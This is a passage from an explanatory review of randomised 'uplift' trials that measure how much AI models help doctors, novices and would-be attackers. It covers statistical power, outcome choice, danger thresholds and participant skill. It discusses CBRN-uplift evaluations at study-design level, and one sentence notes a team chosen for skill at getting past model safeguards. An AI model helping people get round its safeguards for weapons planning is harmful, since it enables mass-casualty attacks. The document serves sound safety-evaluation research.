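Everett and colleagues credit the redesign for the gains, since the model alone scored about as well in the earlier trial. That is plausible, but their trial had no group using an ordinary chatbot. Their participants also had more experience with generative AI, with 39% using it at least weekly, compared with 16% of the doctors in the earlier trial.

The new workflow could lose information when the model was given the doctor's answers first. Its supposedly independent list then contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when it had not been given any answers. The model's agreement was therefore weaker confirmation than it appeared. After consulting it, doctors' scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

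If the redesign did cause most of the gain, a null result with an ordinary chatbot does not show the most a model can contribute. Someone could write better instructions for the same model after the trial.

#### Doctors trained to use AI

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports the largest gain of these trials. The trial ran in Pakistan from December 2024 to May 2025, and 58 doctors completed it. Doctors with GPT-4o averaged 71.4%, and those with conventional resources averaged 42.6%. The adjusted difference was 27.5 points (22.8 to 32.2). GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it.

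LUMS, a university in Lahore whose staff took part in the research, says that every doctor first completed 20 hours of training, which included recognising when the AI is wrong. The researchers trained both arms before assigning access, so the trial measures what GPT-4o adds for trained doctors. It does not measure what training adds, although the researchers conclude that AI education is critical. To measure the effect of training, they would have needed to give the model to some untrained doctors as well.

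The Pakistani control group's much lower score is another possible reason for the large gain. Doctors who score 74% without AI can gain at most 26 points, which is less than the Pakistani doctors gained.

| Trial | Control | Assisted | Model alone | Share gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| McDuff and colleagues, diagnosis | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% | 50% |
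| *GPT-4 assistance*, treatment and testing | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% | 91% |
| Everett and colleagues, model first | 75% | 85% | 87% | 83% |
| *LLM-trained physicians*, diagnosis | 42.6% | 71.4% | about 83% | 71% |

These shares are rough, and the trials differ in their tasks, doctors and scoring. For Goh and colleagues, the confidence interval for the doctors' gain alone allows a share of up to about half. Still, the medical evidence as a whole no longer fits the pattern of a strong model that helps doctors little. In four of the five rows, doctors gained at least half of the model's lead, although they did not score higher than the model in any row.

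All of this later evidence concerns doctors, who can judge a suggested diagnosis far better than most patients can, so it does not show that the public would now do well with a chatbot. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical tests but thought it unclear whether users would benefit.

### What CONSORT-AI asks trials to report

CONSORT is a widely used checklist for reporting randomised trials, and CONSORT-AI is its 2020 extension for medical trials of AI. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, the extension adds 14 items, which cover the algorithm's version, the origin of its training data, the policy on updates and how people interacted with the system. Before a trial begins, researchers following a companion checklist, SPIRIT-AI, should specify the intended use, the input data, the interface and the plan for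 handling updates.

A product name alone doesn't identify a model's version. Goh et al. and Everett et al. both tested "GPT-4", about a year apart, and Everett et al. list updates in between as a possible reason for differences in the model's score.

*Principles and Guidelines* argues that both checklists assume a fixed product in a regulated medical setting, whereas general-purpose models change quickly and participants may use them without permission. It also finds that existing standards give little guidance on reporting what instructions users received, how much the AI did on its own and how people changed or accepted its output. The last of these matters most for explaining a null result. Bean and colleagues needed transcripts to count how often a model had named a relevant condition that the user then left out, though they could have reported that the chatbots did not help without them.

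## How many participants and which outcomes can reveal uplift

Several uplift trials found no statistically significant difference between their arms. The meaning of such a result depends on the trial's statistical power, which is the probability that it would find a significant difference if a difference of a given size existed. Power depends on the number of participants, the size of the difference and the outcome researchers measure.

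### How many people a trial needs

Researchers conventionally aim for 80% power with a two-sided test at the 5% level. "Two-sided" means that the test looks for harm from the model as well as benefit, and 5% is the chance of a false alarm if the model has no effect. For a task that people either pass or fail, a standard approximation gives the number of people needed in each arm:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

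Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the success rates in the control and assisted arms. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The term in square brackets measures the random variation in the two arms. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference between the success rates, halving that difference roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

Suppose that 5% of people succeed with ordinary tools and the model raises this to 10%. Then

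$$n = \frac{7.85 \times (0.0475 + 0.09)}{0.05^2} \approx 430$$

Detecting a rise in the success rate from 50% to 65% takes about 170 people per arm. A rise from 5% to 10% is harder to detect, even though it doubles the success rate, because it adds only five successes per hundred people instead of 15.

Most of the trials were much smaller than this. The table shows the smallest rise that a trial of each size could detect with 80% power using a pass-or-fail outcome.

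| Trial | People per arm | Starting from 5% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert group | 25 | up to 34% | up to 85% |
| Active Site's laboratory trial and RAND's cyber trial | about 77 | up to 19% | up to 72% |
| The medical trial with the public | about 325 | up to 11% | up to 61% |

These figures are somewhat optimistic for the smaller trials, because the approximation works poorly when very few people succeed.

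Hong and colleagues calculated their sample size in advance, expecting 18.8% of the control arm and 40.4% of the assisted arm to complete the core laboratory tasks. Detecting that difference with a one-sided test and 90% power required about 75 people per arm. Forecasters predicted rates of 12% and 27%, which would have required about 115 per arm.

In the control arm, 6.6% of participants finished. The team had expected 53% of control participants to succeed at cell culture, and 55% did. But only 18% succeeded at cloning, compared with the 58.5% expected, and only 12% at virus production, compared with the 42% expected. With 6.6% of the control arm finishing, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, which would have raised the completion rate to about 12%.

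Low power also distorts significant results. If the true rise is from 5% to 10%, the result of a trial with 77 people per arm will be significant only if the observed gap is at least about 8 percentage points. Any significant result in favour of the model would therefore overstate the true gain of 5 points by more than half.

Comparing the uplift of two groups takes even more people. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* states that such comparisons need about four times the sample of the main comparison. This holds if the groups are the same size and their uplift differs by as much as the average effect the trial was designed to detect. The trial by Aguirre and colleagues, with 157 participants, was therefore far too small to settle whether novices gain more than technically trained people.

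Running the laboratory trial with 860 people, at 156 hours each, would take about 134,000 hours of participants' time. Several smaller trials could together supply enough participants if they measured the same outcomes. Under the guidelines, researchers should report enough detail for others to combine their results.

### Floors and ceilings

A trial that counts only end-to-end success can suffer from a floor effect, in which the task is so hard that almost nobody in either arm succeeds. Suppose a task has three stages, and control participants have an independent 40% chance of passing each. Then 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%, complete the task. If the model raises the chance at each stage to 50%, the completion rate rises to 12.5%.

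Even if a model nearly doubles the completion rate, a trial with 77 people per arm might expect only about five finishers without the model and ten with it. Detecting that difference with 80% power would take about 360 people per arm. If the model raises the chance of passing each stage from 20% to 25%, completion also nearly doubles, from 0.8% to 1.6%, but detecting the change would take about 3,100 people per arm. RAND's harder cyber challenges had this problem. Sperisen and colleagues report that participants almost never completed them, even with AI.

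The 6.4% figure assumes that the stages are independent, which is doubtful because people differ in ability. Someone careful enough to succeed at one laboratory procedure is more likely to succeed at the next. In every row of the table below, 40% of people pass each stage without the model and 50% pass with it.

| How ability varies | Complete all stages without the model | Complete all stages with the model | Ratio |
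|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has the same chance at each stage | 6.4% | 12.5% | 1.95 |
| Half have a 70% chance at each stage and half a 10% chance; the model adds 10 points for everyone | 17.2% | 26.0% | 1.5 |
| The same people pass every stage | 40% | 50% | 1.25 |

When the same able people pass every stage, more participants finish the whole project, which weakens the floor effect. But the model also raises the completion rate by a smaller proportion, so multiplying the gains at each stage can overstate its effect on the whole project.

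In planning their trial, Hong and colleagues assumed a moderate correlation between success at cell culture and success at virus production. Without that assumption, the success rates they expected at each stage would have implied completion rates of about 13% and 31%. They treated cloning as unrelated to the other tasks, but in the trial, participants who succeeded at cloning also tended to succeed at virus production.

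A ceiling effect is the opposite problem. If experts already perform a task almost perfectly, the model can barely improve their scores, and the trial doesn't show how it would affect less capable people.

Researchers can use a pilot study to find tasks of moderate difficulty, but making a task easier may also make it less like the real threat. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, cites practitioners who describe a related trade-off between following a threat from end to end and examining particular steps in depth (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025). A step studied in depth is easier to measure, but a gain there may not change whether anyone completes the whole process.

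### Measuring more than success or failure

Researchers can learn more from each participant by recording how far that person got. Here is how the choice of outcome affects the three-stage example, in which the stages are independent and the model raises the chance of success at each one from 40% to 50%.

| Outcome | Control arm | Assisted arm | People needed per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing all three stages | 6.4% | 12.5% | about 360 |
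| Passing one chosen stage | 40% | 50% | about 385 |
| Average number of stages passed before the first failure | 0.62 | 0.88 | about 240 |
| Average number of stages passed when everyone attempts all three | 1.2 | 1.5 | about 130 |

Counting the stages each participant passes can reduce the necessary sample here by almost two-thirds, while measuring a single stage does not reduce it. This requires everyone to attempt every stage, so researchers have to give people who fail one stage the materials to start the next. The reduction also depends on the stages being at least partly independent, because if the same people pass each stage, the count contains no more information than one stage does.

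#### Progress through the steps

Hong and colleagues analysed the furthest step each person reached with a proportional-odds model. In its simplest form, the model is

$$\log \frac{P(\text{reaching step } k)}{1 - P(\text{reaching step } k)} = a_k + b \times \text{AI}$$

where AI is 1 for people in the assisted arm and 0 for everyone else. Each step has its own difficulty, *a*ₖ, but the effect of the AI model, *b*, is the same throughout. The analysis therefore assumes that access multiplies the odds of reaching every step by the same factor. If AI helps people start but misleads them later, one number will conceal both effects.

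Progress also matters less than completion for assessing danger, because an attacker who finishes nine of ten steps may have nothing usable. Hong and colleagues argue that people who reach later steps may be more likely to succeed eventually. This is reasonable, but testing it would require giving participants more time.

#### Time to completion

The laboratory trial's six-day gain in cell culture is the difference between arms in restricted mean survival time, the average time participants went without succeeding, up to the end of the study. Participants who never succeeded contribute the full length of the study to that average.

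People who drop out before the end are harder to deal with, because the usual method assumes they would have gone on to succeed at the same rate as those who stayed. If people tend to leave because they are struggling, that assumption makes their arm look faster than it was, and it biases the comparison if such departures are more common in one arm. The result also depends on the time limit, and a model that saves six days may not matter to an attacker with no deadline.

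Participants in the laboratory trial could work on several tasks at once, so Hong and colleagues treat completion time as a measure of overall efficiency rather than of speed at a single task.

#### Pooling several tasks

The laboratory trial's pooled estimate came from a hierarchical Bayesian model. A simple version of such a model gives each task *j* its own difficulty *a*ⱼ and each person *i* their own level of skill *s*ᵢ:

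$$\log \frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = a_j + s_i + b_j \times \text{AI}_i \qquad\qquad b_j \sim N(\mu, \tau^2)$$

The effect of AI on each task, *b*ⱼ, varies around an average *μ*, and *τ* measures how much it varies. If the effects seem similar across tasks, the model moves each task's estimate towards the average, especially for tasks where few people succeeded.

This assumes that the tasks are of a common type, which is doubtful for cell culture and cloning. Five tasks also provide little information about *τ*, so the estimate depends partly on the researchers' prior assumptions about plausible values. Hong and colleagues tried four models, which gave broadly consistent overall estimates but different estimates for individual tasks.

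### Choosing the outcome in advance

Each of these outcomes is defensible, so a researcher who reports only the one with the best result may sincerely believe it was the most sensible measure all along. Choosing an outcome after seeing the results, however, raises the risk of a false positive. If a model has no effect and researchers test four independent outcomes at the 5% level, the chance that at least one will be significant is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. The chance is smaller when the outcomes are correlated, but still above 5%.

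Preregistration limits this freedom by putting the hypotheses, outcomes and planned analysis on public record before the data are available. The guidelines recommend naming a single primary outcome, along with the smallest effect the trial can detect and the smallest that would matter in practice. Researchers can still analyse other outcomes if they label those analyses as exploratory.

Some changes to a trial's analysis plan are legitimate. Hong and colleagues had registered a test that becomes unreliable when few people succeed. They replaced it with an exact test before they knew who was in which arm, so they could not have known which arm the change would favour. But their pooled estimate was unplanned, so it is a hypothesis for the next trial to test.

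Relying on a single primary outcome is risky when nobody knows how hard the task will be. A team could reduce the risk by registering a fallback, for example that progress will become the primary outcome if fewer than 15% of all participants finish. The team could then check the overall completion rate without looking at the arms separately.

The Bonferroni correction, the usual adjustment for testing several outcomes, divides the significance level by the number of tests. When the outcomes measure much the same thing, the correction is stricter than necessary and makes real uplift harder to detect. Combining related measures into one score beforehand avoids much of this problem.

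### "No significant uplift" and "no large uplift"

A result that is not statistically significant may still be compatible with a dangerous effect. Suppose two trials each find a gain of 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of −2 to 6 in the larger trial and −15 to 19 in the smaller. Neither gain is significant. If a government considers a gain of 10 points dangerous, the larger trial provides good evidence against a gain that big, but the smaller one does not.

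To show that uplift is small, researchers can reverse the usual test. They assume that the gain is at least some margin *δ*, and reject that assumption only if the whole confidence interval lies below *δ*. This is a one-sided form of equivalence testing, which the guidelines suggest for studies that expect little or no effect. If 5% of people succeed in each arm, a trial needs about 300 people per arm for an 80% chance of ruling out a gain of 5 percentage points.

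The margin can be a difference or a ratio, and the choice affects the conclusion. For example, the laboratory trial provides good evidence against a large difference in completion but not against a large ratio.

A trial with a floor effect can still help estimate danger. If none of 77 assisted participants succeed, the trial has not measured uplift, but the true success rate among such people under those conditions is probably below 4%. That may not be reassuring if one success could be catastrophic. Lowering the limit to one in a thousand would require about 3,000 assisted participants, all of whom fail.

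### Testing against a danger threshold

Trials are more useful when they test whether uplift exceeds a threshold that officials or developers have decided is dangerous, because the decision to release a model seldom depends on whether uplift is exactly zero. If the whole confidence interval is above the threshold, the model has crossed it. If the whole interval is below, the trial has ruled out uplift of that size. If the interval includes the threshold, the result is inconclusive.

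Gupta and colleagues published a framework in July 2026 and used it to test an unreleased model at Amazon with 527 non-experts, who planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Experts scored the plans on many measures. An increase on any measure counts as "material uplift" if it is statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction and is at least 10% of the measure's range. On a scale from 0 to 100%, for example, the average must rise by at least 10 points. The increase must meet both conditions for plans written from scratch with the model and for existing plans revised with it.

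Only the radiological domain met this standard. Amazon then trained the model further and strengthened its content filters, and in a follow-up test the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

Requiring a minimum effect size prevents a large trial from triggering an alarm over a trivial gain, and setting that minimum beforehand makes the decision harder to manipulate. But the framework tests whether uplift differs from zero and then checks whether the estimate reaches 10%, which does not test whether the true uplift is above or below 10%. If the true gain on a measure is exactly 10%, the estimate will fall below 10% about half the time, however many people take part. Having to pass both comparisons lowers the chance of detection further, although other measures may still trigger the alarm.

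The framework also has no verdict for inconclusive results, so a domain can fall below the threshold either because the model adds little or because the trial was too small to detect a difference. The study was large overall, but in each domain it compared only 35 to 49 people who planned with the model from the start against 85 to 92 without it.

Correcting for multiple tests makes this problem worse. If a domain involved 29 comparisons, for example, each would need a p-value below about 0.0017, and the trial would need roughly twice as many people to keep the power of a single test. The correction is justified because a positive result on any one measure can raise the alarm, but it makes the trial more likely to miss a real danger.

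Requiring uplift in both kinds of planning is harder to defend. An attacker needs only one useful way to work with the model, and Gupta and colleagues report that the two kinds of uplift sometimes moved in opposite directions. Under this requirement, a model that greatly helped people write new plans but could not improve old ones would not count as providing uplift.

A fixed threshold of 10 percentage points can also miss a large relative increase when the baseline is low. In the biological domain, one average rating of an assisted plan's chance of causing mass casualties was 2.6%. Even if that were five times the control figure, the rise would be far less than 10 points. For rare and catastrophic outcomes, a threshold should account for the ratio between the groups as well as the difference.

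The developer could fix these weaknesses within the same framework. It could treat a domain as safe only if the upper end of each confidence interval falls below the threshold, and collect more data when the result is inconclusive. It could apply the same standard to the retest after mitigation, because a trial with low statistical power could miss uplift that is still above the threshold.

### A stricter significance level

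The guidelines recommend a significance level of 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05 for novel claims about the effects of AI, on the grounds that early studies set precedents and researchers in a new field have many choices in how they analyse their data. With a two-sided test and 80% power, the stricter level requires about 70% more participants. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% would take about 730 per arm instead of 430, and detecting a rise from 50% to 65% would take about 280 instead of 170.

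For studies that measure scores, the guidelines suggest planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual scores vary). At the 0.005 level, that takes between about 170 and 300 people per arm. According to the guidelines, a study with 30 people per arm has less than 20% power to detect an effect of 0.4. This is true at the 0.005 level, where the power is about 10%, but at the usual 0.05 level it is about a third.

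If researchers adopt the stricter significance level without recruiting more people, they will miss more real effects. In a trial with 430 people per arm, the power to detect the rise from 5% to 10% would fall from 80% to 50%. That loss may be worth accepting to avoid a false claim that AI makes office workers more productive, but it is not worth accepting when the trial is meant to warn about weapons, as OpenAI's objection to significance testing implies.

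The guidelines soften the rule by recommending that researchers treat p-values as a continuum and describe evidence as "suggestive", "strong" or "very strong". They also warn against treating a non-significant result as proof of no effect. Nobody has yet tested whether following the 33 guidelines improves research, a limitation the guidelines acknowledge.

### What STREAM says about uplift studies

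STREAM's formal criteria apply to benchmarks, and McCaslin and colleagues say this version does not cover everything an uplift study should report. An appendix offers preliminary advice based on interviews with people who have run such studies. It recommends that reports make clear what a study does and does not have the power to show, especially when limited resources have kept the sample small. It adds that small studies can still be valuable if their conclusions are not overstated. For more detailed rules, it refers researchers to medical reporting standards such as CONSORT and to public registries for trial plans.

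One of the benchmark criteria would be particularly useful for uplift trials. Developers meet it by stating which scores would be compelling evidence that a model has or lacks a dangerous capability, and when they chose those scores. A developer applying this to an uplift trial would have to say in advance how low the upper limit of the confidence interval must be before it treats a null result as reassuring.

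## Whose skill the participants represent

A trial's result describes people like its participants, however many take part. Trials of dangerous tasks usually recruit novices, because the main worry is that a model could let someone without training do what used to require an expert. But researchers use "novice" for very different people, and the word refers only to knowledge of the field, while how much a person gains from a model may depend at least as much on how well they use it.

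### What counts as a novice

| Trial | Who counted as a novice |
|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, laboratory tasks | Someone with at most two weeks of hands-on work in cell culture, molecular cloning or a common method of measuring genetic material |
| Zhang and colleagues, written biology tasks | Someone who reported little or no experience of complex biological experiments |
| Gupta and colleagues, biology plans | Someone with at least one college-level life-science course but no degree in the field or equivalent experience |
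| Romero-Severson and colleagues, laboratory pilot | An employee of a national laboratory who had never worked in a wet laboratory |
| Aguirre and colleagues, cyber exercises | Someone in a lower skill tier than the "technical participants" |

Under the first definition, a philosophy student who has never taken a science course and a biology graduate who has only worked at a computer are both novices, but Gupta and colleagues would have excluded them.

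Hong and colleagues recruited participants around Boston through universities, social media, recruitment platforms and community events. Most were undergraduates. Half of the sample came from biological fields, 32% from other sciences, technology, engineering or mathematics, and 18% from the humanities or elsewhere. Few had done much practical work. On a 30-point scale of biology experience, the control arm averaged 4.4 and the assisted arm 5.0, and about half of those points came from pipetting.

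Differences in biology experience seem to have mattered little for cell culture, the only core task with enough successes to test this. Each standard deviation of extra experience multiplied the odds of success by an estimated 1.02 (95% confidence interval 0.72 to 1.43). Scores on a test of nonverbal reasoning predicted success much better, with an odds ratio of 1.91 per standard deviation (1.24 to 2.94). On that estimate, someone with a 60% chance of success would have about a 44% chance if they scored one standard deviation lower.

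The participants averaged about 115 on the reasoning test, which is higher than about five in six people in the general population would score. The 127 people who took the test did so at the end of the study, so the average probably leaves out many who had given up. Still, the participants were inexperienced and well above average in ability, so they represent bright, untrained students reasonably well but the average member of the public poorly.

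Zhang and colleagues describe participants ranging from science students to expert red teamers, who test models by trying to get harmful output from them. Some participants had also worked on evaluating language models or writing prompts. Someone with this kind of experience can know almost no biology but be unusually good at getting information out of a model.

### Field knowledge and AI-use skill

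Someone with field knowledge can tell which details matter and notices when an answer cannot be right. AI-use skill is the ability to get correct, usable help from a model, for example by describing a problem fully, supplying a photograph or document, comparing several models, or starting again when a conversation has gone wrong. The two overlap because people who don't know what is relevant struggle to describe a problem fully, as patients' conversations with chatbots showed.

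Zhang and colleagues' participants often did worse using the models than the best model did alone. They scored 0.253 against the model's 0.492 on a molecular biology test, and 0.422 against 0.605 on LAB-Bench, a set of questions about research tasks. They beat the best model by 0.278 to 0.211 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, but a few participants had found some of those questions posted online.

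Using a model well may sometimes mean trusting it more. In the same study, 83.1% of assisted participants tried to verify what the models told them, and those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. A novice who checks a correct answer against a document they barely understand may wrongly reject the answer. But the study did not randomise deference, so people who deferred more may also have differed in other ways. In the laboratory trial, where models often gave wrong advice on cloning, deferring to them could have led participants into mistakes.

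### How an average can hide a large effect

Skill at using AI may be an effect modifier, a trait that changes the size of an effect. In a hypothetical trial, for example, 5% of participants might use models very well and benefit, while everyone else uses them too poorly to benefit.

| | Without the model | With the model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users (95% of participants) | 5% | 5% | none |
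| Skilled users (5% of participants) | 5% | 45% | 40 points |
| Everyone | 5% | 7% | 2 points |

A trial with 77 people per arm would contain about four skilled users in each. On average, about five people would succeed with the model and four without, too small a difference to distinguish from chance. Detecting a rise from 5% to 7% with 80% power would take about 2,200 people per arm. A trial of skilled users alone would probably need only 20 or so per arm.

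The average of 2 points is not wrong. It is the correct answer for any population with the same mix of users. If *π* is the share of skilled users, and *U*ₛ and *U*ₒ are the gains among skilled and ordinary users, then

$$\text{average uplift} = \pi\,U_s + (1-\pi)\,U_o$$

The trial estimates the average gain for its own share of skilled users, *π*. If half of the people who might attempt an attack were skilled users, the average gain across the whole group would be 20 points instead of 2.

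Attackers may well include a higher proportion of skilled model users than a sample of paid volunteers, because they choose their own project, can spend months learning to use a model, and can copy what works from others. The proportion could also be lower, since most attackers are not students at American universities. Paskov and colleagues note that policy decisions often depend on rare or adversarial behaviour, while a trial measures an average. If a model helps only one in twenty people trying to build a weapon, the average effect may be small, but those few could account for nearly all the additional harm.

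### The evidence from the laboratory

The four hours of AI training in Hong and colleagues' trial covered prompting, working with images and documents, and guarding against invented answers. The exercises were set in situations close to biology, but the training included no examples from the study's tasks.

Assisted participants averaged 23 prompts a day, but the total text processed over the eight weeks ranged from almost none to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments in which models process text). Despite the training, 40% of them never uploaded an image, even though a photograph of cells or equipment might show what a beginner cannot describe.

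People have read the 40% as a sign that novices left much of the models' ability unused. The count covers only OpenAI's and Google's models, because the records from Claude did not include uploaded files. Claude accounted for about a quarter of the text, so some of these participants may have sent it images. People who uploaded more images did not do better at cell culture (odds ratio 0.95, interval 0.59 to 1.52), though those with the most problems may have sent the most photographs. The co-author who wrote about the trial for METR concedes that more data are needed to know whether images help.

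Hong and colleagues also tested whether participants who reported more prior experience with language models gained more from them in cell culture. They detected no such pattern (p = 0.12). With each additional standard deviation of experience, the estimated odds ratio for the effect of AI access was 0.57 times as large (interval 0.28 to 1.16).

The estimate points towards experienced users gaining less, and the upper limit is evidence against uplift rising steeply with reported experience. The test could easily have missed a weaker relationship. Judging by the width of the interval, it had an 80% chance of detecting one only if the model's odds ratio changed by a factor of about 2.8 for each standard deviation of reported experience. A fairly inexperienced and a fairly experienced user are two standard deviations apart, so the odds ratio would have to differ almost eightfold between them.

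It is also weak evidence about skill. Someone who has used a chatbot every day to polish essays has plenty of experience but may never have tried to solve a practical problem with one, and the shared training may have narrowed any differences between participants. Cell culture was the core task that people could most easily do without a model. Knowing when to distrust a model should matter more in cloning, where wrong advice held many people back, but too few participants succeeded at it to test this. A trend fitted across the whole sample could also miss a handful of exceptional users.

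### Motivation and persistence

Hong and colleagues paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study protocol. This kept attendance high, at an average of 37 of the 39 sessions. As described, though, the pay did not depend on success at the tasks, whereas an attacker in effect benefits only from succeeding.

Greater motivation would probably raise success rates in both arms, but its effect on the gap between them depends on how hard the task is. Suppose attempts are independent and the model doubles the chance that each one succeeds.

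| Attempts | Easier task: control | Easier task: assisted | Harder task: control | Harder task: assisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 41% | 67% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 20 | 88% | 99% | 2.0% | 3.9% |

On the easier task, persistence first widens the gap from 10 points to 26, then narrows it to 11 because a patient person eventually succeeds without the model. On the harder task, the gap keeps growing over this range and the ratio stays close to two. A trial of people who give up early could therefore overstate or understate the uplift for people who persist. Real attempts are not independent, because people learn from failure or repeat the same mistake.

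Researchers could test the effect of motivation by randomly assigning both access to the model and a large bonus for success. They would need far more participants to see whether the bonus changed the uplift, and money would still be an imperfect substitute for ideology or revenge.

### Teams and experts

Most of the trials tested people working alone, but a group needs only one member who is good at using AI. If 5% of people have that skill, a random team of three includes at least one of them about 14% of the time, and a group can also seek out such a person. In Mouton and colleagues' planning exercise, the highest-scoring team was the one chosen for its skill at getting past safeguards, although there was no comparable team with only web access. Trials with teams are harder to run, and they need more participants because each team counts as a single observation however many members it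 has.

People who already know the field are even less well represented. The laboratory trial's two-week limit on experience excluded people who can do most of a project but are stuck on one part. Hong and colleagues point out that experts can ask precise questions and recognise bad answers, which may explain why other researchers report that AI speeds up the work of trained scientists. But experts have less to gain on tasks they can already do, so they may not benefit more than novices.

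Novices matter because there are so many of them. Suppose one person in a thousand has the relevant training, and trained and untrained people are equally likely to want to cause harm. A model that raises the trained group's success rate by 10 percentage points would add about as many successful attackers as one that raises everyone else's by 0.01 points. No feasible trial could detect a gain of 0.01 points, and trials of novices provide no evidence about gains among trained people.

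The assumption of equal intent may also be wrong. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult behind the 1995 nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway, had members with graduate training in science, and the FBI attributed the anthrax letters of 2001 to a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory. If experts learn to exploit each new model before novices can, a safety policy triggered only by uplift among novices will also take effect late.

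In its account of the trial, METR agrees that studies of expert teams are essential and explains why they are harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit. An assessor can check whether someone completed an established procedure, but it is much less clear what counts as success in designing something new. Such research could also itself produce dangerous knowledge and would need closer oversight.

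### Do trials understate or overstate the danger?

The main argument that these trials understate AI uplift concerns learning. METR argues that many participants may be slow to learn how to use a model well, and that other people may take months to build useful tools around it. An attacker can take the time to learn and can wait for those tools, whereas participants in the laboratory trial were not allowed to study in the evenings.

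The participants did, however, have eight weeks of practice, far more than most chatbot users get on a single project, and by the end they thought the models were less helpful than they had in the second week. Practice alone may therefore not be enough to make someone a better user. Participants whose experiments fail do not find out whether the advice was wrong, they worded the question badly or they made a mistake in the procedure, which makes it hard to improve.

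The case that trials overstate the danger starts from their favourable conditions, with able, educated participants working openly in a safe, fully equipped laboratory.

This is a strong reason to think that the success rates are too high for the outside world, but it is a weaker reason to think that the uplift is. Let *r* be the chance that an attacker gets as far as a working laboratory, and suppose that the model does not affect *r*. If *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the success rates in the laboratory without and with the model, then

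$$\text{risk difference} = r\,(p_1 - p_0) \qquad\qquad \text{risk ratio} = \frac{r\,p_1}{r\,p_0} = \frac{p_1}{p_0}$$

If only one attacker in ten gets as far as laboratory work, a gain of 15 percentage points in the laboratory becomes 1.5 points overall, while the ratio does not change. If the model also helps people find equipment and suppliers, which the trial could not have measured, both figures will be higher than calculated here.

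The two arguments can therefore both be right, because one is about how many people would succeed and the other is about how many times a model would multiply that number. METR leaves open whether trials overestimate or underestimate real effects. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

### Performing with a model and learning from it

A person who completes a task with a model may have learned how to do it, or may be no more able to do it without the model than before. Both count as uplift, but the difference matters for safeguards, because a developer who cuts off a user's access removes the ability only if the user has not learned the task.

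In a trial published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026, consultants at Boston Consulting Group attempted data-science tasks outside their own expertise. Those with a model performed much better than the control group, whom the researchers had trained in web search. But when the consultants later answered questions without AI, those who had used the model showed no comparable gain in knowledge. Training the control group makes the comparison fairer, since both groups had some instruction. The result combines the effects of the model and of lessons in using it, and this combined effect may be what matters for an attacker who learns to use one.

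In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a trial with 52 mostly junior software developers, Anthropic found that participants learned less when they had an AI assistant. They completed short tasks with a programming library that was new to them, with or without the assistant, and then took a quiz without it. The assisted group averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the other group, and was not significantly faster at the tasks. Participants who asked the assistant for explanations tended to do better on the quiz than those who had it write the code, but they chose how to use it, so the gap may partly reflect existing differences between them.

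Data from student security competitions fit the same pattern. CyLab Academy reports a 43-point gap in improvement rates between cohorts from before and after AI arrived, and concludes that students can now get the right answer without building the skill. However, other things also changed over those six years, including who took part.

An attacker working on a computer may never need to learn anything as long as the model keeps working, but in a laboratory somebody has to handle the cells. The laboratory trial did not test participants without their models afterwards, so the earlier successes in cell culture could reflect faster learning or merely better instructions. A final attempt without AI in either arm would have helped to distinguish these explanations, and would add little to the cost of a future trial.

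### What researchers could do about it

Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested measuring AI-use skill during recruitment, taking it into account in the random assignment, training participants, and adjusting for skill in the analysis. Adjustment is the weakest of these because it cannot make up for having recruited very few skilled users, and skill measured during the trial may be affected by which arm a person was in.

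Stratified assignment means sorting participants by skill and then randomising within each group. In the invented example, with eight skilled users among 154 people, simple random assignment would put two or fewer of them in the assisted arm about one time in seven. Stratifying puts four in each arm. Hong and colleagues stratified only by whether people came in the morning or the afternoon, to ensure enough space. Sorting by AI-use skill as well would take little effort, but four skilled users per arm are still too few to learn much from.

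Researchers could address the shortage directly by screening applicants. They could give every applicant a harmless practical problem to solve with a model, score the results, and recruit many of the best performers. This would measure skill better than asking about past experience. The best performers would probably also be more capable and more technical than other people, so researchers would need to randomly assign some of them to a control group. The trial would then estimate how much a model helps skilled users, but researchers would still have to estimate how common such users are among the people of concern.

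Longer training has the advantage of testing the claim that novices would gain more from AI if they learned to use it. Researchers could randomly assign half of the assisted arm to four hours of training and the other half to forty, then compare the two groups to measure the effect of the extra training. The medical trial in Pakistan lacked such a comparison. The training would have to avoid teaching biology, or the control arm would need the same biology lessons.

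Such a trial would also distinguish how well people use AI for a task now from how well they would use it a few years after a model's release. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees said that people often confuse the two. Decisions about release depend on the second, but even forty hours may not be enough to measure it, because people will also develop new methods over those years.

Expert arms are the hardest to fill, because experts are few and differ greatly from one another. A crossover design, in which each expert does one task with the model and a matched one without it, in random order, removes much of that variation. If *ρ* is the correlation between a person's scores on the two tasks, then

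$$\frac{\text{people needed in a crossover}}{\text{people needed in two separate arms}} = \frac{1-\rho}{2}$$

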